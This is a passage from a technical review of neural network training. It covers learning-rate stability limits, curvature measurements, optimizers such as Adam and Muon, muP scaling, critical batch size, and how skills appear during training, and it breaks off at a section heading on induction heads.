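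- **Tolerance.** Cai's group required the limit to be within 10% of the rate in use, while Meterez's group accepted a factor of two. A limit 1.8 times the current rate would count as the edge for one team and not for the other.
- **Curvature.** Meterez's group kept only the part of the curvature that can't be negative, whereas Cai's kept all of it and added a penalty.

Meterez's group raised the objection about duration against an earlier version of Cai's paper. It still applies to the later version, which also uses 50 steps for the 43-million-weight model. The test by Meterez's group seems better suited to finding slow, noise-driven instability. Running Cai's simulation for thousands of steps at small batch sizes would help settle the matter.

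Both teams rely on the quadratic approximating the real loss well, and Meterez's group tested this. They trained on the quadratic from each checkpoint and then measured the real loss of the resulting model. From the checkpoint 90% of the way through training, the quadratic predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for most of the remaining run. From the halfway checkpoint, its predictions failed almost immediately with the two smaller batch sizes and stayed accurate for 1.9% of the token budget with the largest. The learning rate gradually decreased in these runs, and when it was held constant instead, the predictions were poor even late in training. The quadratic can therefore help to locate a nearby stability limit, but it can't predict a whole training run.

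### What the curvature looks like

Theories that predict power-law learning usually assume a particular distribution of curvature across directions. Meterez and colleagues measured that distribution in their language model. The full table of curvatures would have more than 10¹⁶ entries, so they used a method that only needs the product of the table and a chosen direction. Computing 1,200 of these products let them estimate curvatures more than a million times smaller than the largest. Each checkpoint required about 750 gigabytes of memory.

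At small and medium batch sizes, the sharpest directions formed a distinct group of roughly 8,000, about the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. They lay mostly in the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible token. Beyond this group, the curvature of the nth direction fell roughly as n^−0.96. This exponent hardly changed with batch size, and Adam's rescaling didn't alter it. Adam can reduce the sharpest curvatures, but it seems to leave the relative flatness of the other directions unchanged.

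With an exponent near 1, flat directions are slow to learn, but whether this matters depends on how much of the loss lies in them. The group estimated that the loss training could still remove in the nth sharpest direction falls only as n^−0.1 to n^−0.2. If that held across the whole network, the sharpest million directions would hold only about 1% of this remaining loss. Many theories assume a much steeper decline, with most of the remaining loss in relatively few directions.

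Slow learning along flat directions could therefore slow overall learning in large networks. In nearly all of the group's tuned runs, however, the gap between the loss and its floor shrank roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the number of tokens. Their theory predicts this pattern when noise, rather than unlearned flat directions, accounts for most of the remaining error. The measurements cover one network size, so they can't show whether the balance between these two sources of error changes as networks grow.

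The two teams also report very different amounts of negative curvature. Cai's group found it to be small compared with the largest positive curvature. After Adam's rescaling, Meterez's group found it about as large as the largest positive curvature with a batch of 64, and significantly larger with 1,024. Meterez's group suspects that the cause is units that almost never activate. The gradients for such a unit are nearly zero, so Adam divides by a tiny number and greatly magnifies any curvature for that unit. Rare tokens can have a similar effect. Cai's group removed text containing them before measuring, which may explain part of the difference.

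### Muon and other optimizers

Most of these results are for Adam or AdamW, a common variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Muon instead adjusts each layer's gradient matrix so that all its independent directions have about the same strength.

At the stability limit of ordinary gradient descent on a parabola, each step leaves the loss unchanged and exactly reverses the previous step. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether these two signs of the limit still coincide under Muon, using language models with 22 million to 1 billion weights. Most of their experiments left out momentum.

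In the 130-million-weight model, a version of sharpness adapted to Muon approached 2 divided by the learning rate, much as ordinary sharpness does in gradient descent. But the expected change in loss from a single step reached zero earlier, when the curvature along the actual step was much lower. Consecutive steps were nearly perpendicular rather than opposite, typically measuring between −0.05 and −0.03 on a scale where −1 means exact reversal and 0 means perpendicular. With momentum, the typical value was about 0.71, so successive steps pointed broadly the same way, yet the expected change in loss from one step was still near zero.

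The group then doubled the learning rate partway through training, at step 7,000, for one copy of the 130-million-weight model and left another copy unchanged. The higher rate raised the loss at first, but within 1,000 steps the expected change per step had returned almost to zero. After the usual final decline in both copies' learning rates, the copy with the doubled rate had the lower loss. The 22-million-weight model gave the same result. A learning rate that raises the loss on the next step can therefore still lower the final loss, although the original rate may simply have been too low. Chen and colleagues had not yet repeated the tests with different random seeds.

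The usual stability formula can also be far off for other optimizers. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a small image network with 13 of them, using the full dataset at each step. The product of learning rate and sharpness settled between 0.79 and 21 times the predicted limit. Adam and AdamW were typically within 5% of the prediction. AdaGrad, an older method that scales each weight's update using that weight's accumulated past gradients, had the largest discrepancy.

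Lee and Lee argue that the formula uses the curvature in the sharpest direction, while an optimizer's actual step may lie mostly along flatter ones. When they measured curvature along the step itself, most of the differences between optimizers disappeared. Chen's results for Muon fit this explanation. Sharpness alone is not enough to predict how large a step an optimizer can usefully take.

### Width and depth

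A wider network usually needs a lower learning rate for each weight, but it can still learn as much per step. Each unit in a layer sums signals from all the units in the layer before it. The Adam optimizer changes every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so if a layer has ten times as many inputs and the effects of these changes add up rather than cancel, each unit's output changes ten times as much. Dividing the learning rate by ten brings the change in output back to its original size.

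This is the idea behind muP (maximal update parametrization), which Yang, Hu and colleagues set out for large models in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). For the hidden layers of a network trained with Adam, the rule is:

learning rate = base rate × (base width / width)

The method also adjusts the starting weights and the output layer, so that a learning rate tuned on a narrow model stays close to the best one for a wide model.

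Depth causes a similar problem. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its result to a running total. With more layers, more changes accumulate in that total at every training step. In one experiment, the best learning rate halved between 8 and 24 layers unless the model was rescaled. CompleteP, an extension of muP by Dey and colleagues, shrinks each layer's contribution instead:

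new total = old total + (base depth / depth) × layer's result

This change lets the hidden layers keep the same learning rate as depth increases. Meterez and colleagues used CompleteP, so their quoted learning rates look unusually high. The method divides the base rate by the width of the hidden layers, which is 1,024 units in their models, so a base rate of 1 corresponds to an actual rate of about 0.001.

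These rules weaken the third premise of the bottleneck argument, because a learning rate that falls tenfold with width can leave the change in the network's output about the same. A limit on learning speed per step depends on how much the network's predictions can usefully change, and the learning rate for an individual weight is a poor measure of that. But even if the best learning rate is stable, a larger model may still need more steps to reach its best loss.

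### Longer runs

Even in a network of fixed size, the best learning rate falls as training gets longer. Bjorck and colleagues, in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024), found that it declines roughly with the cube root of the number of training tokens:

best learning rate ∝ tokens^(−1/3)

Training on eight times as many tokens would halve the best learning rate, and training on a thousand times as many would cut it to a tenth. The weights could still move farther in total if every step pointed the same way, because the number of steps rises faster than the learning rate falls. With a fixed batch size, a run a thousand times longer at a tenth of the rate would increase this maximum distance 100 times.

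Noise offers a more direct explanation of this decline than stability does. In Colomban's solvable model, noise keeps the weights jittering around a good solution. A lower rate reduces the jitter, and a longer run has time to make progress at that lower rate. Stability doesn't obviously explain the decline, since a rate that was safe in a short run could remain safe in a longer one.

Another experiment supplied the extra tokens through larger batches instead of more steps, and the decline in the learning rate nearly disappeared. This is what we would expect if noise caused the decline, because a larger batch averages away some of the noise. But larger batches also keep the number of steps down, which could partly explain the result. Either way, training on more tokens doesn't by itself force the learning rate down. A developer who can use larger batches efficiently may be able to train on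 more data without lowering the learning rate.

### How much a better optimizer helps

If Adam's handling of curvature were a major obstacle, a better optimizer should reach the same loss in far fewer steps. Many papers have claimed large gains, but a new method can look better than it is if its developers tune it more carefully than the AdamW baseline. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion weights. The fastest optimizers, including Muon, worked on whole matrices. They were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for the smallest models, but only 1.1 times as fast for the largest. At a fixed batch size, that would mean about 29% and 9% fewer steps.

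The decline may have come from how the settings changed with model size. Qiu and colleagues derived muP-style scaling rules for these optimizers in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025). With these rules, Muon kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times over AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, but with incorrect scaling the advantage quickly disappeared. So the evidence doesn't establish that better optimizers inevitably lose their advantage as models grow.

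In either case the measured gains are modest. A constant speed-up of 1.4 times shortens every run by the same proportion, but it doesn't change how the number of steps grows with model size. An optimizer would need an advantage that increases with model size to change that, and neither comparison showed one.

### From small models to frontier models

The largest model in Cai's experiments had 787 million weights and trained on about 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 2,000 times as many weights and trained on about 2,100 times as many tokens. Even Chen's billion-weight runs, at about 40 billion tokens each, were far smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A trend measured across a tenfold range of sizes could easily change as models grow another thousandfold.

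The small models also differ from frontier models in ways that affect curvature and noise. Cai's and Meterez's groups both used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, much smaller than large models usually have. This kept the token layers from dominating a small network, but it also reduced the number of rare tokens, which can produce extreme curvature. Both groups filtered out some of the remaining outliers before testing stability, whereas a full-size run has to stay stable despite them.

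Their models were also dense, whereas many recent large models are mixtures of experts. Each expert processes only some of the tokens in a batch, so its gradients may be noisier than expected for the batch size. An expert that rarely receives tokens could cause the same problem for Adam as a rare token does. Experiments on small dense models can't measure how serious these effects are.

Small experiments help rule out simple claims by showing that a network can train well above its estimated stability limit, and that a lower learning rate per weight doesn't have to mean a smaller change in the network's output. But they can't determine the highest useful rate for a model with a trillion weights. The most direct test would repeat Chen's intervention at that scale, by branching a large run at a checkpoint, raising the learning rate in one copy, and training both copies through the final decline.

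## How much of training can run in parallel

The last premise of the bottleneck argument is that steps are serial. But the work inside a step can run in parallel. Each chip computes the gradient on its own share of the batch, and the chips then average their results. A developer with more chips can therefore use a larger batch and take fewer steps. Beyond the critical batch size, though, each further gain in learning speed per step greatly reduces learning speed per example.

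### Gradient noise

The true gradient is an average over all the text the network might be trained on. The gradient from a batch estimates this average, much as a poll estimates the views of a country, and the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much this error slows training. Take a single weight with true gradient g and curvature h, and let v be the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. With B examples in the batch, one step changes the expected loss by:

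−learning rate × g² + ½ × learning rate² × h × (g² + v/B)

The first part is the progress from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. At the learning rate that gives the largest fall in loss, the progress is:

progress = greatest possible progress / (1 + noise scale / B), where noise scale = v / g²

Suppose g is 0.1 and v is 4, so the noise scale is 400. A batch of 40 examples makes 9% of the greatest possible progress, a batch of 400 makes 50%, and a batch of 4,000 makes 91%. The first tenfold increase multiplies progress by 5.5, and the second multiplies it by about 1.8.

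The curvature cancels out of the noise scale for a single weight but not for a whole network, where the full formula counts noise more heavily in directions with high curvature. That formula takes a lot of computation, so McCandlish and colleagues mostly used a simpler version, which divides the total variance across all weights by the squared length of the gradient. The two versions agree exactly if the curvature is the same in every direction, an assumption the group calls unrealistic.

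### The trade-off between steps and examples

Let Smin be the number of steps needed to reach some target loss with perfect gradients. If the noise scale stayed constant, a run with batch size B would need Smin × (1 + noise scale / B) steps. Multiplying by B gives the number of examples, and a little algebra then gives:

(S / Smin − 1) × (E / Emin − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps, E is the number of examples, and Emin is the fewest examples that can reach the target, which is possible only with very small batches. The noise scale changes during training, but McCandlish's group obtained the same relationship by averaging over a run. They defined the critical batch size as Emin / Smin. At that size both brackets equal 1, so the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and examples.

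| Batch size ÷ critical batch size | Steps ÷ minimum steps | Examples ÷ minimum examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

The group tested the theory on eight tasks, including image classification, Atari games and the video game Dota 2. The largest useful batch ranged from tens of thousands of images for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, to millions of moments of play for Dota 2, and the noise scale predicted it to within about a factor of ten. The noise scale also rose as the loss fell during training. These measurements predate modern language models, so they matter now mainly as the origin of the theory.

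### Data matters more than model size

If larger networks had much smaller critical batch sizes, extra chips would do little to shorten their training. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) tested whether critical batch size shrinks as networks grow, using language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. They counted the steps each model took to reach a target loss at many batch sizes, after tuning the optimizer's settings.

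Their definition of the critical batch size is stricter than the 2018 one. It is the largest batch at which training takes at most 20% more steps than perfect scaling would predict, while the 2018 definition allows 100% more. For the 1.2-billion-weight model, their fitted curve implies a critical batch size of 1.3 million tokens under the new definition and 5.7 million under the old one. Much of the confusion about critical batch sizes comes from comparing figures based on different definitions.

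When model size and data grew together at close to Hoffmann's ratio, the critical batch size grew too. To find out which was responsible, the group held each fixed in turn. When every model trained on about 3 billion tokens, a tenfold larger model had a critical batch size only about 22% larger. When the model was fixed at 302 million weights, ten times the data roughly tripled the critical batch size. Making a model deeper instead of wider gave the same result.

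The weak effect of model size has a theoretical explanation. Under muP, the scaling method described earlier, sufficiently wide networks follow almost the same loss curve. If widening a network doesn't change its loss curve at any batch size, it can't change the critical batch size either.

Zhang's group studied how the amount of data affects the critical batch size by analysing linear regression with plain gradient descent. When noise causes most of the remaining error, the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of data. But when most of the error comes from patterns the model hasn't yet learned, the theory gives a critical batch size of one example, so parallel work wouldn't help.

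The language model experiments resemble the favourable case, and other kinds of model can too. *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) covers models that fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. Their critical batch size also didn't depend on model size and grew more slowly than the amount of data.

### From 10 billion to 1 trillion tokens

The fit for data is:

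critical batch size ≈ 22.9 × (training data)^0.47

The units need care. The forecasts that Zhang and colleagues print only work if the data is in millions of tokens and the batch size is in sequences of 512 tokens. Putting both quantities in tokens instead gives batches about a third larger:

| Training tokens | Critical batch, all in tokens | Steps | Critical batch, original units | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
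| 10 billion | 1.1 million | 9,000 | 0.87 million | 11,500 |
| 1 trillion | 10 million | 100,000 | 7.5 million | 134,000 |

In either version, training on 100 times as much data takes between 11 and 12 times as many steps, compared with 100 times as many at a fixed batch size. The second row is an extrapolation, because the longest run used for the fit had about 25 billion tokens, a fortieth of a trillion.

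The first row has some independent support. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs on 10.4 billion tokens with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. With the learning rate tuned for each batch size, the best losses differed by at most 0.004. Training for about 5,000 steps therefore worked nearly as well as training for 40,000, which suggests that the fit, if anything, underestimates how large batches can usefully be at this scale. Zhang's group defined the critical batch size for a single pass through the data, so the fit may not hold for repeated text.

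### Measuring the critical batch size during a run

A single critical batch size for a whole run hides any change along the way. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it at many points in the training of OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, two open language models. From each saved checkpoint, they:

1. Started several copies of the run with different batch sizes.
2. Multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the change in batch size.
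3. Trained each copy on another 2 billion tokens.
4. Took the largest batch whose loss was within 0.01 of the loss from every smaller batch.

The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens (4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each). The two models followed similar curves despite their difference in size.

Merrill's group also calculated the simple noise scale at checkpoints of both models. It underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for OLMo 7B it didn't follow the same trend. This error matters in practice because OpenAI's report on GPT-3, its 2020 language model, mentions the noise scale, and other researchers have since worked on better ways to estimate it. Both approaches indicate that the critical batch size depends little on model size itself, but they give different values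 for it.

The theory behind the noise scale assumes plain gradient descent, while the OLMo models train with Adam. It also assumes equal curvature in all directions, but Meterez's group measured curvatures that differed by more than a factor of a million. The simple version will be too low if the noise lies in sharper directions than the gradient does, which is plausible because gradient noise tends to be stronger where curvature is higher. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) redefines the noise scale for some optimizers other than plain gradient descent, including some related to Muon.

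The branching method could also err in the other direction. At 17 million tokens per batch, a copy takes only about 120 steps before the comparison. Late in training, the loss hardly falls over 2 billion tokens, so even a wasteful batch might finish within 0.01 of an efficient one. The choice of threshold can also explain part of the gap between noise scales and measured critical batch sizes, which *OpenGNS* (2026) compares for several types of network. For a classification task, most of the gap disappears under the original 2018 threshold, but in general its direction stays the same whichever threshold the comparison uses.

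Whether the levelling off is permanent matters more for scaling. If the critical batch size stopped growing at 17 million tokens, every further doubling of the data would double the number of steps. Zhang's fit puts no upper limit on the critical batch size. Merrill's group tried to derive a similar law from their own curves and concluded that it was unclear whether the curves and the law were compatible.

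Recent practice weakly supports the view that the critical batch size keeps growing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained with batches six times the size of the OLMo plateau. At the plateau's 17 million tokens per batch, its training would have taken about 2.7 million steps instead of 447,000. Zhang's fit, extrapolated very far, gives a critical batch size of 44 to 60 million tokens for a run of that length. The DeepSeek run shows that a large model can train successfully with batches six times the plateau, but not how much data they waste.

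### Increasing the batch size during training

If the critical batch size starts near zero and then grows, a large batch is most wasteful at the beginning. Batch-size warmup avoids this by starting small and increasing the batch later. Merrill and colleagues tried it on OLMo 1B, using 608 billion tokens of main training and 50 billion in a final stage. They started with 1,024 documents per batch, then doubled the batch after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. They compared this with two runs at fixed batch sizes:

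| Run | Steps saved | Final training loss | Loss on answers to test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1,024 documents | 0% | 2.549 | 1.000 |
| Warmup from 1,024 to 4,096 | 43% | 2.543 | 1.008 |
| Fixed at 4,096 documents | 75% | 2.551 | 1.019 |

Warmup cut the run from about 157,000 steps to 89,000 and gave the lowest training loss. The large fixed batch saved far more steps and raised the training loss by only 0.002. However, it did worst on the test questions, and the small batch did best. Each kind of run was done only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

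*LIBRA* (2026) lists several large models whose developers increased the batch size during training, including Llama 3 (from 4 million to 16 million tokens) and MiniMax-01 (from 16 million to 128 million). *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) offers one possible reason this works, based on a model in which gradient noise grows as the weights move away from their starting values.

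The best time to increase the batch size depends on whether the developer wants to save computation or serial training time. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) recommends using a small batch for most of training and switching to a large one late. The loss then quickly catches up with that of a run that used the large batch throughout. Both runs take the same number of steps, so the late switch saves tokens and computation but no serial training time. The schedule in *Seesaw* (2025) coordinates increases in batch size with the learning rate. It cut serial training time by about 36% while matching the loss from a standard schedule.

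### Separate terms for steps and batch size

The 2018 trade-off implies that a run always needs fewer examples with a smaller batch, so the most data-efficient batch is a single example. Schaipp points out that this conflicts with experiments using AdamW, in which the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a given token budget grows with that budget.

His formula, with one term for batch size and another for steps, allows for this. It gives a best batch size of about 0.3 million tokens for a run on 10 billion tokens and 4.1 million for a run on 1 trillion. The number of steps rises about 7.4 times, from 33,000 to 242,000. These batches are smaller than the critical ones because they minimise the loss, whereas using a critical batch involves some waste to save time. Other published fits that Schaipp lists have exponents from 0.38 to 0.69. Across that range, 100 times the data would need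 between 4 and 17 times as many steps.

The formula also implies a limit on parallel work. An infinitely large batch removes the batch-size term but leaves the term for steps, which only more steps can reduce. The formula assumes that neither term depends on the size of the network, so it can't count as separate evidence for Zhang's result.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) go further in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* and argue that the 2018 trade-off fails for much of modern training. Many developers now hold the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it only at the end. During the constant phase, smaller batches at first needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, but later larger batches needed fewer. The group therefore proposes a minimum batch size and a most efficient batch size for each target loss, both of which rise as the target loss falls.

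However, these experiments used the same learning rate, 0.0006, for every batch size. Noise leaves an error that grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size, so a small batch at a fixed rate stops improving early. Lowering the rate for the small batches might remove much of the crossing. The result is a good guide for choosing a batch size at a given learning rate, but it doesn't show that small batches inherently can't reach a low loss.

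### Momentum and better optimizers

To use a batch ten times as large without wasting data, each step has to move the weights about ten times as far. Plain gradient descent can do this only up to a point, because curvature limits its learning rate. *Momentum in large-batch training* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) shows how momentum helps in a linear model with power-law curvatures, trained on each example once.

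Along flat directions, where momentum makes steps build up, the effect of keeping a fraction β of the previous step is:

effective learning rate = learning rate / (1 − β)

With β at 0.9 the effective rate is 10 times the ordinary one, and at 0.99 it is 100 times. After an initial phase, the remaining error is roughly:

(steps × effective learning rate)^−s + noise × effective learning rate / batch size

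Here s measures how easy the task is. Raising the batch size and the effective rate tenfold leaves the noise term unchanged, while the first term reaches the same value in a tenth as many steps. In this model, ordinary momentum therefore raises the critical batch size. Nesterov momentum, a variant that computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights, also suppresses noise and uses data more efficiently at some large batch sizes. Simulations of the linear model support the predicted rates, but the evidence from neural networks is only qualitative.

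Language models already get much of this benefit, since Adam includes momentum. In a 151-million-weight model, Zhang and colleagues found that momentum made little difference with very small batches but mattered more as the batch grew. Raising the momentum coefficient β from 0.9 to 0.975 hardly changed the critical batch size.

A better optimizer can also lower the minimum number of steps. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) tests Gauss-Newton, a method that uses much more information about curvature than Adam does. With batches so large that increasing them further saved almost no steps, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps, while Muon needed about 16 times as many. But each Gauss-Newton step usually requires many smaller calculations in sequence, so this reduction in steps doesn't mean that training is 16 times faster.

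### What remains serial

Larger networks need more training steps mainly because developers train them on more data. When the amount of data stays the same, a larger network doesn't seem to need many more steps. If compute grows a thousandfold under Hoffmann's rule, Zhang's exponent implies about 6 times as many steps, close to the 4.5 times from Schaipp's formula.

More chips can't remove this growth entirely, because the minimum number of steps rises too. In Zhang's fitted curves, the minimum is about 1,300 steps for the 85-million-weight model, which trained on 1.7 billion tokens, and 3,900 for the 1.2-billion-weight model, which trained on 25 billion. The minimum tripled while the data grew 14-fold. At its critical batch size, the larger model needs about 21,000 steps, so even unlimited chips could cut the count only about fivefold, and the data and computation needed would rise steeply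 as the count fell.

Some training steps must therefore still run one after another. Their number grows much more slowly than the amount of training data, at least within the range that experiments have covered. How long these steps take also depends on whether the hardware can process ever larger batches without slowing down.

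## Experiments on when skills appear during training

A language model's loss is an average over text that requires many skills, from matching brackets to recalling where someone was born. The average can fall steadily while one skill barely improves for thousands of steps and then improves abruptly. Researchers call the flat stretch a plateau. If a higher learning rate or a larger batch can't shorten some plateaus, they could slow training even when the average loss scales well. Experiments on plateaus measure learning speed per step and per example, mostly in networks small enough to retrain many times.

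### Sparse parity

Much of what researchers know about plateaus comes from a puzzle called sparse parity. Each example is a string of n random bits. The label is 1 if k particular bits contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The learner isn't told which k bits matter. Suppose n is 6 and the relevant bits are the first, third and fourth. The string 101001 has two ones in those positions, so its label is 0. Flipping the fourth bit changes the label to 1, while flipping the sixth leaves it at 0.

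A learner that uses the first and third bits but misses the fourth still gets only half the labels right, which is no better than chance. If three of 50 bits are relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets, and testing a wrong set doesn't show how close it is to the right one. The puzzle needs little data, though. Twenty examples usually rule out every wrong set, and with 60 error-free examples, ordinary linear algebra finds the right one quickly. Any slowness therefore comes from how gradient descent searches.

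In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of small network on strings of n = 10 to 30 bits, of which k = 2 to 4 were relevant, using new examples at every step. With a suitable learning rate, every kind of network solved every version of the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of trials. The number of steps needed grew as a power of n, with a larger exponent for larger k. In almost all the networks, accuracy stayed near 50% for most of training and then climbed rapidly.

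### Progress beneath a flat loss

Two results suggest that the sudden success does not come from a random search. A random search would sometimes succeed near the start, but Barak's group never saw this in a million trials. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights. Runs that began from the same weights but used different random batches finished at similar times.

The gradient contains weak evidence about the right answer from the beginning. Weights attached to relevant bits receive a slightly stronger average gradient than the others. With n bits, k of them relevant, the difference shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2). For 100 bits, three of them relevant, it is roughly 0.01, and detecting it against random variation of size 1 takes about 1/0.01², or 10,000, examples. A small batch can't reveal the difference in one step, but the effect accumulates over many steps. The group tracked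 the largest change in any weight and found that it grew throughout the plateau.

An idealised network from the same paper makes it possible to calculate how this growth stays hidden. Take three groups of 100 bits, each bit written as +1 or −1, with one relevant bit per group. The network computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the three sums. All the weights start at 1. On average, gradient descent leaves the irrelevant weights alone, and each relevant weight w grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. Since all three are equal, the rate is w², which gives:

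w = 1 / (1 − time), where time = learning rate × steps

The 99 irrelevant bits in a group typically add up to about 10 in size, so they outweigh the relevant bit until w approaches 10.

| Time | Relevant weight | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |
| 0.98 | 50 | over 99% |

The relevant weights grow fivefold before accuracy moves more than three percentage points from chance. Barak and colleagues proved that for networks of this type with at least three relevant bits, the plateau takes up nearly all the training time when n is large.

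A big enough batch can remove most of this plateau. The group's theory shows that with a batch of about n^k examples, or about a million for 100 bits with three relevant ones, the relevant bits stand out after a single step. Getting past the plateau then takes many examples but few serial steps. Extra width helped less. On a 40-bit puzzle, widening the network reduced the number of steps up to a point, after which the number stayed level. This experiment therefore gives no reason to think that a larger network needs longer to learn the same skill.

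### Why intermediate patterns shorten the wait

Parity is slow to learn because nothing simpler leads to the answer. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) made this idea precise for a learner that must find one unknown direction in N dimensions and sees one new example per step. A random starting guess has a correlation m of only about 1/√N with the right direction. Near m = 0, the loss falls in proportion to m^k, where k is a property of the task called the information exponent, so the slope that guides learning is proportional to m^(k−1). This slope is useful from the start if k is 1, but is only about 1/N at the starting point if k is 3.

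| Information exponent | Examples needed to find the direction | With N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | 1,000 |
| 2 | N × log N | 7,000 |
| 3 | N² | 1 million |
| 4 | N³ | 1 billion |

These figures leave out constants and, in the last two rows, some logarithmic factors. Once the guess correlates substantially with the answer, the learner needs only about N more examples. When the exponent is 3 and N is 1,000, it uses about 99.9% of its data for the initial search.

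Many tasks depend on several inputs, and learning about one can help with the next. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, describe this with a quantity called the leap. They write the target as a sum of products of inputs and order the terms so that each adds as few new inputs as possible. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds. With d inputs, a target with leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps to learn, and never fewer than about d.

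| Target (each z is +1 or −1) | Leap | Steps | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | d | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | d | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | d³ | 1 million |

All three targets involve the same four inputs. In the top row, z₁ correlates with the target by itself, so the network finds it quickly. z₂ is then the only unknown part of z₁z₂, so it becomes easy to find too. In the bottom row, the network must find all four inputs together. The middle row shows how much one intermediate pattern can help, although the estimates again ignore constants and logarithms.

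Linearised networks, whose features stay fixed, can't use these stepping stones. They need at least about d⁴ examples for both the top and bottom targets.

Abbe's group conjecture the general rule but have proved it only for a particular class of targets, using networks with one hidden layer and a modified form of training. They also suspect that reusing examples could cut the data requirement to about d^(L/2), or 10,000 examples instead of a million for the bottom row. Barak and colleagues found that networks could learn parity from a small, repeated set of examples. In some of these runs, the network memorised its training strings long before it could label new ones, a delay known as grokking.

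### The domino effect

A network ordinarily learns many skills at once, and they compete for the same weights. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam to train a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, whereas it would have taken ten times as long if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. Its rapid improvement began just as the network finished learning the common task. The researchers call this pattern the domino effect.

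They trace it to the way Adam rescales gradients. Sign gradient descent, an extreme version of Adam, moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Suppose that for some weight the common skill contributes a gradient of +0.9 and the rare skill −0.1. The total is +0.8, so the weight moves a full step in the direction that suits the common skill. When the common skill's gradient falls to nearly zero, the rare skill's gradient determines the direction, and the weight still moves a full step. Plain gradient descent works on both skills from the start, but its steps for the rare skill are always small. In the group's simulations, the time plain gradient descent took to learn the rare skill grew in inverse proportion to the skill's frequency. With sign gradient descent, that time levelled off at twice the time for the common skill, and Adam came in between.

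The group built three toy models of this competition, each simpler than the one before:

- **Geometry model.** Each skill corresponds to a direction in weight space, and the network's level of skill is the distance it has moved that way. An ordinary optimizer trains the weights on a loss that counts each skill according to its frequency.
- **Resource model.** This version drops the weights and treats learning as the division of a limited resource. Each skill's share is its frequency times the fraction still unlearned, divided by the total of these products over all skills plus a constant for waste.
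- **Domino model.** Frequencies differ so much that the network learns one skill at a time, and each takes equally long.

For two skills with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and no waste, the resource model gives the rare skill 10% of the resource at the start. That share rises to about 87% by the time the network has learned 99% of the common skill. In both the resource and domino models, total training time grows in proportion to the number of skills.

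Skills can also appear later in training because they build on earlier ones. In another experiment, a network learned the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. Progress on the four-bit task sped up sharply as soon as the network had mastered both two-bit tasks. When the group replaced the four-bit task with the parity of four unrelated bits, which is just as hard on its own, the network learned it much later. The network must have reused what it had learned from the two-bit tasks, as the theory of leaps would suggest.

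Liu's group tried three ways to speed up training. One was to give each skill its own weights. A network had to compute the squares of two numbers, x and y, but y was zero in 99% of the examples. In nearly all of 100 runs, a standard network took at least twice as long to learn y² as x². Splitting the network into two unconnected halves made the times about equal in most runs, but the designer has to know in advance which skills to separate. Mixtures of experts also divide a network, but the group didn't test whether they gain the same benefit.

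Another change gave more weight to tokens that the model predicted badly, on the theory that these often involve rare skills. The group tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, over 10,000 steps. It worked best when they used it for only the first 2,000 steps. Using it for longer helped less or even slowed training, perhaps because some tokens are unpredictable and keep a high loss however long the model trains.

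They also replaced Adam with sign gradient descent for a small network learning modular addition, a standard test for grokking. After 10,000 steps without weight decay, accuracy on new problems was around 90% with sign gradient descent and close to zero with Adam. These demonstrations are small, and the toy models ignore overfitting and assume that each example involves only one skill.

### Induction heads and sparse attention

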